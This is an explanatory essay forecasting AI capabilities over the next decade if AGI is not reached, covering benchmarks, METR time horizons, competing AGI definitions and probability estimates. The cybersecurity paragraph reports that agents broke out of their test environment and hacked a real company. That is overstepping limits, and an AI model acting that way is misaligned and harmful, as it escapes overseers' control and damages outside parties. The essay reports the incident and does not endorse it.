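# What AI could do in ten years if artificial general intelligence is not reached

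## What is being asked, and where does AI stand at the end of 2026?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches humans across nearly all cognitive tasks. Forecasters define the threshold differently, and many expect someone to reach it within a few years. The question here is what AI could do in ten years if nobody has built AGI by then.

Ten years from now is late 2036, and most published work stops earlier. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), a planning study for the British government, and the second International AI Safety Report, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), both look to 2030. A few forecasts reach 2035. Any statement about 2036 therefore has to extend an earlier figure by making some assumption about the years in between, and a few extra years matter a good deal in this field. Seven years ago GPT-2, then OpenAI's best language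 model, could only just stay on topic for a couple of paragraphs.

The question matters even to readers who expect AGI by 2030, because confident forecasts also allow for it taking longer. *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, an essay from 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation that takes short timelines seriously, puts the chance of AGI by 2035 above 50%, which still leaves a large chance that it arrives later or not at all. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz sees a substantial chance of superintelligence as early as 2027, but also argues that it is a bad plan to presume the crucial events happen that year and have no fallback if they take longer. A health service or a ministry of education needs a similar fallback, with some level of AI to prepare for if the most dramatic forecasts fail.

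"AI short of AGI" covers every system below the AGI threshold, even one that outperformed all experts in most fields but persistently failed in a few.

### The basic notions, with one example

Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given date, can now usually do alone a programming job that takes a skilled person three hours. An example is adding a feature to an unfamiliar program, with automatic tests that show whether the feature works. General-purpose models differ from narrow AI, which does one kind of task, such as weather forecasting. In early December 2026, the frontier models include Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, all released between 9 and 17 November, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).

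A model of this sort is a huge collection of numbers, called parameters, that are set during training. In the first stage, pretraining, software gives the model a piece of text with a gap, compares the model's prediction with the real text, and slightly adjusts the parameters to make the next prediction closer. The software repeats this trillions of times. For the three-hour job, pretraining supplies knowledge of programming languages and of how people have written similar features.

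Much of a model's ability to finish a program, rather than just know about programming, comes from reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem, a checker marks the result, and the training software adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. This method suits programming, where tests can mark an attempt almost at once, and mathematics with known answers. Researchers call such tasks verifiable because a program can check the result quickly. The method works less well where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, gives the choice of a new research direction as an example. This difference probably explains a good part of the unevenness in what today's models can do.

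All of this takes computing power, or compute. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to make a model, a number so large that people write it as a power of ten. Inference compute is what the finished model uses when it works, and users can buy more of it. When OpenAI let its 2024 model o1 reason for up to 100 times longer than normal, its accuracy on coding problems kept rising. On the three-hour job, a user could pay for one attempt, or for twenty and keep whichever passes the tests.

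Most serious use of AI now involves agents, which are models with a memory and a set of tools that let them open files, run tests, read error messages and try again. What AI can do depends partly on how much someone will spend on it. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the median researcher at the company used $2,400 worth of coding agents a day in October 2026, at list prices, and the top tenth used $23,000 worth or more.

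Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks. A benchmark is saturated when the top scores are close to the maximum, so it can no longer separate the best models from each other. GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, is a typical example. In 2023, GPT-4 did slightly better on it than random guessing. In late 2024, o1 scored 70%, about as well as people with doctorates in the relevant field. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that ranks models, dropped the test from its index because it was saturated. In the same update, it added a benchmark built from multi-week office projects, each with thousands of source files.

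### Task length as a yardstick

The best-known attempt at a more meaningful measure is the time horizon, which METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). The researchers timed people with the relevant expertise on a set of tasks, most of them in software. They then ran models on the same tasks and fitted a curve relating each model's success rate to the time people took. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human time, at which it succeeds half the time. Its 80% horizon, the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, is always shorter.

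The three hours in a three-hour horizon refer to how long a person would take, and the model may finish in minutes. The figure holds only for the kind of task in the set, so it does not mean that the model can do anything a person could do in three hours.

Task length matters because, according to METR's blog version of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), agents seemed to struggle more with stringing many actions together than with the skills needed for any single step. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time and cannot repair its mistakes has about a 12% chance of getting through 20 steps. At 99% per step, the chance is about 82%. A small gain in reliability can thus make a useless agent useful, which is one reason progress can look sudden.

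80,000 Hours reports that by September 2026 the best models had passed a time horizon of 16 hours at 50% success, where METR's original tasks ran out, while their horizon at 80% success was about three hours. A model should therefore finish about eight of ten three-hour programming jobs. Whether that is good enough depends on how much work it takes to find the other two. Automatic tests make this almost effortless, but if a senior engineer has to read every line, much of the saving disappears.

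The Government Office for Science warns that time horizons are specific to the tasks used to measure them, and that a long horizon does not imply the same autonomy across real work. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, then climbs steadily. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains.

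### What frontier models do well, badly and hardly at all

The strongest results are in mathematics, code and cybersecurity. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of problems that its makers had released just over a year earlier and designed to stay out of AI's reach. The research group Epoch AI has moved on to a collection of 50 open research problems, and by September it listed six of them as solved by AI. OpenAI claims that an internal model has solved over 100 open problems.

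In programming, an Anthropic engineer asked Fable 5.2 to build an operating system from an empty folder. The model directed more than 1,000 subordinate agents around the clock for eight days and produced a system that boots on a laptop, with drivers, windows and an installer, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. This is Anthropic's account of its own demonstration. In cybersecurity, more worrying evidence came from outside the laboratory. In July 2026 a large group of agents found several unknown software flaws, broke out of their test environment and hacked a real company, Hugging Face.

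These successes have something in common. A proof checks or it doesn't, the laptop boots, the break-in works.

Agents are less reliable at long, loosely specified work, and the first good measurements of it came in late 2026. OpenAI estimates how often agents complete real tasks from its own research without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, success rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Progress was fast, but the success rate on a three-hour task from real work is still closer to 50% than to the 80% on METR's test set. The kind of work matters as much as its length. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs, but on only 25% of tasks in writing the code that serves models to users.

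In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the investor and writer Ramez Naam uses such data to estimate the length of tasks that AI can complete with 80% success. His estimate is about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, the latter after adjusting upwards for ambiguous or unsolvable requests, compared with several hours on METR's benchmark. Naam acknowledges that part of this gap comes from how task length is measured. METR's times come from generally skilled people, and a specialist who already knows the code might need as little as a tenth of the time. A task that counts as three hours on the benchmark could therefore count as 20 minutes inside a company. This doesn't explain the whole gap, because his figures differ by a factor of more than 30.

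Other test results are consistent with the direction he describes. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. In a 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR turned to longer and more open-ended tasks. One required models to design new evaluations for AI systems. METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America, and the models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

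AI sometimes fails because it misunderstands what the user wants. Mowshowitz (thezvi) judges in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but often misreads the request. The model is also inconsistent. On a benchmark of questions about real spreadsheets and reports, it answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts, according to OpenAI figures in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). If every question were equally hard, that would correspond to about 91% on a single attempt, which is the number a casual user would notice.

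Physical tasks lag behind both. Bengio and colleagues found in February that leading systems still had trouble counting objects in an image and reasoning about physical space. Robots remain well behind software, although Fable 5.2 showed a large improvement in controlling a simulated robot.

AI companies now use their models to build the next ones, which affects how long any description of AI's abilities stays true. METR spent 11 weeks examining this at Anthropic and estimated that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR credits AI with most of the speed-up by October 2026, and that human researchers remain in control. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October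 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whom Naam cites, think that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. How much of it AI caused is still disputed, and the answer affects how quickly AI might improve in its weak areas.

### A level is a profile

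All this is hard to compress into a single number that could be forecast for 2036, as the scores of two frontier models show. Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (thezvi) collects many of these scores, and Hindustan Times gives others. Most are the developers' own figures.

| Benchmark | Kind of work | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | Scientific research by an agent | 74.6% | 68.1% |
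| FrontierSWE v2 | Programming by an agent | 69.9% | 65.5% |
| RoboDojo | Controlling a simulated two-arm robot | 64.9% | 29.8% |
| AutomationBench | Business workflows | 51.4% | 41.4% |
| Legal Agent Benchmark | Legal assignments | 7.2% | 8.6% |

The ranking of the two models reverses in the last row. The gap between them also varies from row to row, and is small in programming but large in robot control. Such uneven performance is usually called "jagged", meaning that a system can excel at something hard and fail at something that looks easier.

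Readers also can't conclude from a column of scores that Fable 5.2 is ten times better at science than at law, because the marking rules differ too much. On Harvey LAB-AA, another legal benchmark, a piece of work has to meet every requirement, and one invented citation brings the score to zero on the main measure. Under rules like these, a model could do most of each assignment properly and still score close to zero. Low scores can also have odd causes. Fable 5.2 did poorly on Vending-Bench, where a model runs a simulated vending business. It placed small orders and overpaid for stock, partly because its reasoning treated suppliers' collapses as staged tests.

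Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that benchmarks can rank models but cannot show how much better one is than another, because a small gain in score may reflect a large gain in ability, or the reverse. One more degree Celsius is the same amount of extra heat anywhere on the thermometer, but no measure of AI ability has equal units like this. Fithian's finding about the time horizon is an example of the problem.

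A useful description of AI in 2036 has to specify the tasks, how long they are, how often the system succeeds and what an attempt costs. It also has to allow for people judging the same mix of abilities differently. Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI at work, called Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI", in the same month that Epoch AI found it fell short of an ordinary employee.

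## Where do forecasters draw the line below general intelligence?

Whether Fable 5.2 is "almost" AGI depends on the definition of AGI, which nobody has settled. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the American research organisation RAND, lists eight common definitions. Some describe the work a system can do, such as the "most economically valuable work" in OpenAI's founding charter. Others describe the effects of AI, such as "transformative AI", which means AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

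Anyone who assumes that AGI has not arrived by 2036 has to define AGI, because the definition determines the most capable system that the assumption still allows. Sarma and colleagues report that in policy exercises in 2024, participants' recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

### Four tests and a referee

Forecasting websites need a definition that a referee can apply years later without much argument, so they tend to use lists of concrete tests. Metaculus, where members of the public post forecasts and build up a track record, has two such questions. A user of the site, Anthony (2020), wrote the easier one, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*. The harder one is about "the first general AI system". Both require a single system to pass four tests.

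| | Weakly general AI | First general AI system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conversation | Pass for a human in a chat, to the standard of the Loebner Silver Prize, a chatbot award | Pass for a human for two hours, using text, images and audio, with judges who are trying to expose it |
| Language and knowledge | Score 90% on Winograd schemas | Average 90% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects |
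| Problem-solving | Beat three-quarters of students on the maths section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages | Solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt |
| Action | Learn to explore all 24 rooms of the 1984 video game Montezuma's Revenge in under 100 hours of play | Control a robot that assembles a detailed model of a Ferrari racing car from written instructions |

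The tests for weakly general AI come from an early copy of that question, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question* has a copy of the harder question. A Winograd schema is a sentence with a pronoun that a reader can interpret only with a little knowledge of the world. In "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", "it" means the trophy.

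The system must also be able to do things like explain its reasoning on an exam problem or report its progress in the game, so that four specialised programs joined together would not qualify.

Under the original rules for weakly general AI, the developers can either demonstrate such a system or credibly state that they have one. If people dispute the claim, the question's author and two AI experts vote. The official date is the day the system's abilities first became public, even if the vote comes much later, so a forecast can include dates that have already passed. On 26 October 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus was 3 September 2027, with the middle half of the probability between 23 September 2026 and 1 November 2029. Forecasters were therefore giving roughly one chance in four that some system already announced would turn out to qualify.

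The median forecast on the same day for the first general AI system was 8 November 2030, and the middle half ran from March 2028 to October 2036.

A year earlier, the two medians had been October 2027 and June 2033. Twelve months of fast progress brought the date for the harder question forward by more than two and a half years, but the date for the easier one by only six weeks. The easier question's date had even slipped to June 2028 when Metaculus forecasters looked at it in June 2026. It probably moved so little because what remains of that question depends little on better models. Someone still has to run a proper Turing test and have a frontier model play a 42-year-old video game, and the referees have to accept the results.

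Both lists have quirks that could delay a positive answer. AI companies train their chatbots to admit to being AI and to refuse certain requests, so a judge might identify one by asking for something it won't do. A system that could do every desk job would still not meet the harder question's requirements if it couldn't control a robot well enough to build the Ferrari.

### Definitions based on occupations

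The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) regularly surveys AI experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records on earlier forecasting questions. FRI counts a system as AGI if it outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

The word "every" makes this standard hard to meet. A system that surpassed almost all lawyers, accountants and programmers but was a mediocre negotiator would not meet it. FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts from April and May 2026, in which the median date for AGI was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100. The panel's median probability of that was 80%, so the median dates would be later if they allowed for AGI not arriving this century.

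AI Impacts, a research group, surveys people who have published at leading AI conferences. In its 2023 survey, Katja Grace and colleagues asked when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which they called "high-level machine intelligence". They also asked when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply, which they called "full automation of labour". The median answers were 2047 for all tasks and 2116 for all occupations.

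These dates ought to be close together, because occupations are made up of tasks, and machines that can do every task can presumably do every occupation. Much of the 69-year gap is probably a framing effect, since people give later dates when they picture whole jobs than when they picture tasks. Sarma and colleagues instead attribute the gap to deployment, which they say full automation requires in addition to capability, but Grace and her colleagues told respondents in both cases to think about feasibility and ignore adoption.

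The answers are also three years old, and they had already changed quickly since the 2022 survey, which gave 2060 and 2164. The gap between the answers to the two questions is more useful today than either date.

"High-level machine intelligence" has meant two things. In an older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, it meant carrying out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. It has also meant beating people at every task, which is a far higher bar. Sarma and colleagues use the term in both senses. A headline that gives a date for high-level machine intelligence means little unless it also gives the definition.

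Other occupational definitions widen the range. OpenAI's "most economically valuable work" is comparatively loose because nobody has specified which work counts or how much of it is "most". The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's "top human-expert dominating AI" is much stricter, requiring a system to match or exceed the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks, including adapting to new situations and learning new skills.

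### Scales without a finishing line

Some researchers prefer a scale, which can describe how far AI has got even when people disagree about where AGI begins.

*Levels of AGI* (2024), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, grades AI systems by comparing them with people. An "emerging" AGI matches or somewhat outperforms an unskilled person over a wide range of non-physical tasks. A "competent" one performs at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, and a "virtuoso" one reaches the 99th. A "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. Morris and her colleagues rated ChatGPT as emerging and thought that no general system was competent yet. On this scale, FRI's bar is roughly expert level in every mainly non-physical occupation.

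Some forecasters rate autonomy separately from capability, on a scale from a tool that a human fully controls to an agent that acts independently. A very capable system may still do nothing until someone asks it to.

Dan Hendrycks and co-authors proposed a different kind of scale in 2025. They define AGI as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and they score it on ten abilities, each worth up to ten percentage points: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. The list comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from about a century of mental test data and which underlies most modern IQ tests.

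Sarma and colleagues report that GPT-4 scored 27% on this measure and GPT-5 scored 57%. The total doesn't show how uneven GPT-5's abilities are. It got full marks for mathematics and nothing for storing long-term memories. Weighting each ability equally is also debatable. An employee who forgot everything overnight would lose only ten points on this scale, but much more than a tenth of their usefulness to an employer.

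The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, avoids this problem by not combining its scores into a total. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) uses the OECD's nine indicators, each scored from 1 to 5, with 5 representing human-level ability. Three indicators cover the physical world (vision, handling objects and robotic intelligence). The other six cover language; social interaction; creativity; problem-solving; knowledge, learning and memory; and metacognition and critical thinking.

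Metacognition here means a system's ability to monitor its own thinking, for example by recognising that it doesn't know something. The OECD put late-2024 systems at level 2 or 3 on every indicator. The scales are still a trial version, and with only five levels, a system could improve a great deal without moving from 3 to 4. But unlike a single percentage, they can show that a system is excellent at solving problems and poor at handling objects.

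### How far the definition moves the date

| What has to exist | Who answered, and when | Median date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weakly general AI | Metaculus, October 2026 | September 2027 |
| First general AI system | Metaculus, October 2026 | November 2030 |
| AI better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | FRI superforecasters, spring 2026 | 2047, if before 2100 |
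| The same | FRI experts, spring 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Machines better and cheaper at every task | AI Impacts survey, 2023 | 2047 |
| Machines better and cheaper in every occupation | AI Impacts survey, 2023 | 2116 |

Differences in definition do not explain all of the 89-year spread between the dates in the table. Their effect is clearest within a single group of forecasters. On Metaculus, the date for the harder list of tests is about three years later than the date for the easier one. In the AI Impacts survey, the date for occupations is 69 years later than the date for tasks.

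The forecasts for the harder Metaculus question and FRI's question are 17 to 20 years apart, but the two questions set different bars and were answered by different people at different times. FRI's panel answered in the spring. The Metaculus median for the first general AI system was February 2033 in June, then moved more than two years earlier over the next four months. FRI's panel might have moved its forecast too if asked again in October.

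Sarma and colleagues expect forecasting platforms to give earlier dates than expert surveys, because a list of checkable tests is narrower than most people's idea of AGI and so easier to satisfy. They also find much disagreement that differences in definition can't explain. People with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions.

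Forecasters may also be predicting different stages of the same development. A system can exist in a laboratory well before companies build it into products, and in products well before it affects productivity or employment. In American manufacturing, two to four decades passed between the first adoption of electricity and productivity gains across the sector. Software can spread much faster. ChatGPT, for example, reached 100 million users within two months. Still, as Sarma and colleagues point out, a computer scientist who forecasts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

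### One model, several verdicts

Claude Fable 5.2 shows how much the verdict on a single system can vary.

Fable 5.2 qualifies as an "emerging AGI" on the scale from Morris and colleagues. ChatGPT had already reached that level in 2023, and Fable 5.2 is far stronger. One could therefore truthfully say that AGI of a sort has existed for three years.

Fable 5.2 comes close to passing the Metaculus tests for weakly general AI. It should pass the maths exam and the Winograd schemas. According to 80,000 Hours, GPT-4 could already solve the schemas and beat most high-school students at college entrance exams. Fable 5, an earlier model in the same family, completed Pokémon FireRed in 50 hours from the screen images alone, which is around human level. That makes Montezuma's Revenge look achievable, although, unlike Pokémon, it has jumps that need good timing. The Turing test is the main uncertainty.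 Fable 5.2 could also fail on a technicality, because the original wording allows fewer than ten SAT papers in the training data, and a model trained on much of the internet has almost certainly seen more.

In Hong's tests, however, Fable 5.2 did not meet FRI's bar. It performed worse than an ordinary Epoch AI employee, and the bar requires matching one in the top tenth. A system that fails in one occupation fails overall, so Fable 5.2's success in mathematics doesn't make up for this.

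Current systems cannot keep updating their parameters, which 80,000 Hours lists among their biggest weaknesses. If Fable 5.2 scored zero for storing long-term memories, as GPT-5 did, it could score at most 90% overall on the scale from Hendrycks and co-authors. Giving the model a file of notes to look up would not change this, because Hendrycks and his co-authors regard such aids as workarounds for a missing ability.

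### Does the bar keep moving?

Many people who expect AGI soon complain that sceptics redefine intelligence every time a machine meets the old definition. The history gives them some support. The Metaculus question about "weakly general AI" was originally titled "Artificial General Intelligence", although its author already called the bar "arguably somewhat lower" than in a related question about matching humans. In the 2010s, according to 80,000 Hours, people thought Winograd schemas required true understanding. In 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, because no text explains it. GPT-4 easily answered a question about this.

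A recent case involves the test ARC-AGI-3, a set of small interactive puzzles that come without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. When ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, released it in March 2026, the best frontier model scored about 0.5%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software around the model, and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own methods for managing the information in the model's context. ARC Prize said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI.

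The usual reply is that the early tests were poor proxies. The designers of Winograd schemas, for example, wanted a test that no program could pass just by collecting statistics from large amounts of text. The OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 1* describes how statistical methods did far better on it than anyone had anticipated. The OECD also notes that a speech recognition system can score within a few percentage points of people on a test and still fail to understand speech in arbitrary contexts. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* calls the Turing test "defunct".

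Tests designed for people rely on human abilities tending to occur together. Someone who does well in a hard exam can usually also learn a job, remember last week's meeting and notice when a request makes no sense, so an examiner doesn't need to test those abilities separately. An AI system can do well in the same exam without having them, so its result is much weaker evidence of what else it can do than a person's would be.

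This reply is largely convincing, because there is independent evidence that the 2020 list was missing something. AI can now do most of what the list required but still can't do most jobs. 80,000 Hours says this is partly because jobs tend to involve projects lasting weeks or years, coordination with many people, and novel or poorly defined tasks. None of the four tests for weakly general AI covers any of these.

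If people dismiss every test as a poor proxy once a machine passes it, no machine will ever qualify as generally intelligent. Definitions based on occupations are safer in this respect because they refer directly to the ability to do jobs, not to a proxy for it. They are much harder to check than a video game score, but that difficulty is probably worth accepting for a question about what AI could do in 2036.

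### What "no AGI" allows

If AGI means full automation of labour, not reaching it by 2036 would rule out almost nothing about what AI could do, because machines could still be better and cheaper than people in every occupation except one. Under FRI's bar, AI could outperform nine-tenths of professionals in most office work and still fall short of AGI. Under the harder Metaculus question, AI could do all desk work and still fall short because it could not assemble the model car.

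Under the loosest definitions of general intelligence, the assumption that nobody reaches it by 2036 is very restrictive. To count as weakly general AI, a model would need to improve on Fable 5.2 only enough to pass a conversation test with judges and a test on an Atari game. For no model to do that in ten years, progress would have to stop almost immediately, unless the referees rejected a successful model on a technicality. Under the "emerging" level defined by Morris and colleagues, the assumption is already false.

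AGI defined as matching humans on nearly all cognitive tasks falls between these extremes. It doesn't require a robot, and AI could meet the definition while still failing at one occupation. If AGI in this sense doesn't exist in 2036, AI must still fall short of people across a substantial range of cognitive work. That range could be anything from most office jobs to a handful of abilities that many jobs need, and AI could be superhuman at everything else.

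Even if the most advanced AI stopped improving, large changes would still be possible because its existing abilities would keep getting cheaper. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate that better chips and more efficient methods cut the computing cost of a fixed AI workload by a factor of at least four each year. If that continued, work that costs $1 billion in computing today would cost about $15,000 in eight years and just under $1,000 in ten. They concede that the actual reduction may be smaller and useful work may come to depend on larger models that use up the savings. But they think today's abilities are very likely to become cheap and widely available even if the estimates are wrong by some orders of magnitude. They suggest that almost anyone might then be able to afford to produce hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in one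 batch, or to find and draft fixes for nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet.

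## How likely is a decade without AGI, and what does assuming it change?

Estimates of the chance that nobody builds AGI by late 2036 range from about 25% to more than 99%. Few forecasters give a number for that year, so most of these estimates are calculated from the figures they do give. Much of the spread exists because forecasters define AGI differently.

### What the forecasts imply

The most direct estimate comes from an October 2026 essay by 80,000 Hours. It gives a 40% chance to a fast scenario, in which AI has transformative effects within a few years, and 30% to a medium one, in which this happens more slowly but before 2036. The remaining 30% covers everything else, including a future in which life looks fairly normal for decades, which suggests about a 30% chance of no AGI by 2036. The essay acknowledges that each number can easily move by 25 percentage points depending on the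 day, so the chance could be as low as 5% or as high as 55%.

Two details suggest that 30% is too low. First, these odds assume no major pause in AI development. Second, the medium scenario starts with an "automated coder" in the early 2030s, and AGI may not follow quickly. AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) defines an automated coder as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. 80,000 Hours thinks AGI could come one year after that, or three to ten years after. If an automated coder arrived in 2032, AGI might therefore not arrive until 2038. If cases like this made up a third of the medium scenario's probability, the chance of no AGI by 2036 would be 40%.

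Forecasters on Metaculus are a little more confident that AGI will arrive. In October 2026, they saw about a 25% chance that the "first general AI system" would not arrive by October 2036. They would presumably put that chance lower if the question did not include a robot test.

The Forecasting Research Institute's experts, who use a stricter definition of AGI, are much more doubtful. They give an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and, if it arrives by then, a median date of 2050. Together these imply a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, and so a 60% chance of no AGI by 2050 and a higher one for 2036. If the 40% were spread evenly from 2026 to 2050, about 17 points would fall in the first ten years, leaving an 83% chance of no AGI by 2036. This estimate is rough because multiplying the medians of two different questions is not strictly valid.

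At the other extreme, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI progress, told an interviewer in July 2026 that his median date for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028 (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). Forecasts like this can shift by years without any dramatic event. When his team rebuilt its forecasting model in *AI Futures Model* (AI Futures Project, 2025), its date for fully automated coding moved three to five years later. Much of the change came from lower estimates of how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding.

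### Ten steps to less than 1%

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) gives a far more sceptical estimate. They wrote it for a competition that defined AGI as AI that can quickly and affordably learn to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. They took this to require that such systems already be in large-scale use, including in robots, and listed ten things that would all have to happen by 2043.

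| Step | Probability if the earlier steps succeed |
| --- | --- |
| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% |
| Someone finds a way for AGI to learn faster than people | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour for the work of one person | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, good robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows massively | 46% |
| Human regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
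| AI does not itself cause a delay | 90% |
| Wars do not derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not derail progress | 95% |

The product of these numbers is 0.4%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge that multiplying ten probabilities almost always gives a low answer. If all ten were equal, each would have to be about 79% for the product to reach 10%, and about 93% for it to reach 50%.

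The obvious objection is that the steps are correlated, because if one turns out to be easy, others probably will too. Suppose there are two equally likely worlds, an easy one where each of ten steps has a 95% chance of success and a hard one where each has a 20% chance. Someone who doesn't know which world they are in should give each step, taken alone, a 57.5% chance. Multiplying ten such chances gives 0.4%, the same as in the paper. But the true chance that all ten succeed is about 30%, because in the easy world they tend to succeed together.

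Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated this. Each of their probabilities is conditional on the earlier steps, so multiplying them is mathematically correct. In the two-world example, the correct conditional probability would rise from 57.5% for the first step to 82% for the second, and soon approach 95%. They say they made such adjustments, for example by assuming that a world on track for AGI would build chip factories and power plants far faster than today. Some of their other adjustments lower the probabilities, because they think approaching AGI would make war and regulation more likely.

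It is doubtful that they adjusted enough, especially for the cost step, which has the lowest probability. They guess that AGI will need about as much computation as a human brain, give or take a factor of 10,000. They also estimate that computer hardware was about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than a brain in 2023 and would improve at most about a hundredfold in 15 years. But researchers develop algorithms by running them, so any algorithms they had found that worked and learned faster than people would probably not need vastly more computing power than a laboratory could afford. Finding such algorithms would therefore make a low running cost more likely.

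Even so, raising this step from 16% to 60% would bring the total only to 1.5%. Removing all five possible derailments instead would bring it to about 1.1%. The total is so small mainly because the definition is so strict. Most people would call an AI AGI if it matched people on nearly all cognitive tasks but cost $100 an hour, yet it wouldn't meet this definition. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave a 60% chance that someone invents the algorithms by 2043, and a 24% chance that this happens and the resulting AGI also learns faster than people. On a looser definition, then, their figures suggest a 40% to 76% chance of no AGI by 2043.

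A reasonable estimate seems to be a 30% to 50% chance that by late 2036 nobody will have built AI that matches people on nearly all cognitive tasks. The lower end is close to the most recent figures, which come from 80,000 Hours and Metaculus. The upper end gives some weight to the expert panel and the possibility of a long pause.

### Why the assumption changes the forecast

Extending today's trends and stopping just short of AGI is not a workable way to predict AI in 2036, as the time horizon shows. At 80% success, the time horizon is now about three hours, and 80,000 Hours reports that it doubles every four months. At that rate, it would double 30 times in ten years and reach about three billion hours, or 1.6 million years of full-time work. Even at the pre-2024 rate of one doubling every seven months, it would reach more than 200 years of full-time work.

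We would expect a system like that to be AGI. Assuming no AGI by 2036 therefore means assuming that, before then, either the trend slows sharply or success on the benchmark stops being a good guide to performance on other kinds of work.

In 2021, Kokotajlo asked people what they expected to exist by 2040 even if no very powerful AGI had arrived, and offered his own list, based mostly on continuing trends. One commenter replied that the list's predictions about AI looked odd under that assumption. The commenter thought that if AGI hadn't arrived by 2040, the most likely reason was that current methods worked on some problems, especially those with plenty of data, and failed on most others. Investors would then have lost interest, and chatbots and self-driving cars would have improved much less than the list suggested.

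Kokotajlo said he had tried to include only what seemed certain to happen anyway. He asked whether self-driving cars or billion-dollar models in 2025 would persuade his critic that AGI was near. The critic answered that self-driving cars would, but that expensive models would be weak evidence, since spending mostly shows how close people think AGI is. Kokotajlo found the argument plausible and said it was hard to reason about a future he didn't expect.

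The critic was wrong to expect little growth in the use of chatbots, which became mass products within two years. But the critic was right about conditioning, and a made-up example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose AI progress could be fast, steady or slow, all three are equally likely, and each gives a different chance of no AGI by 2036.

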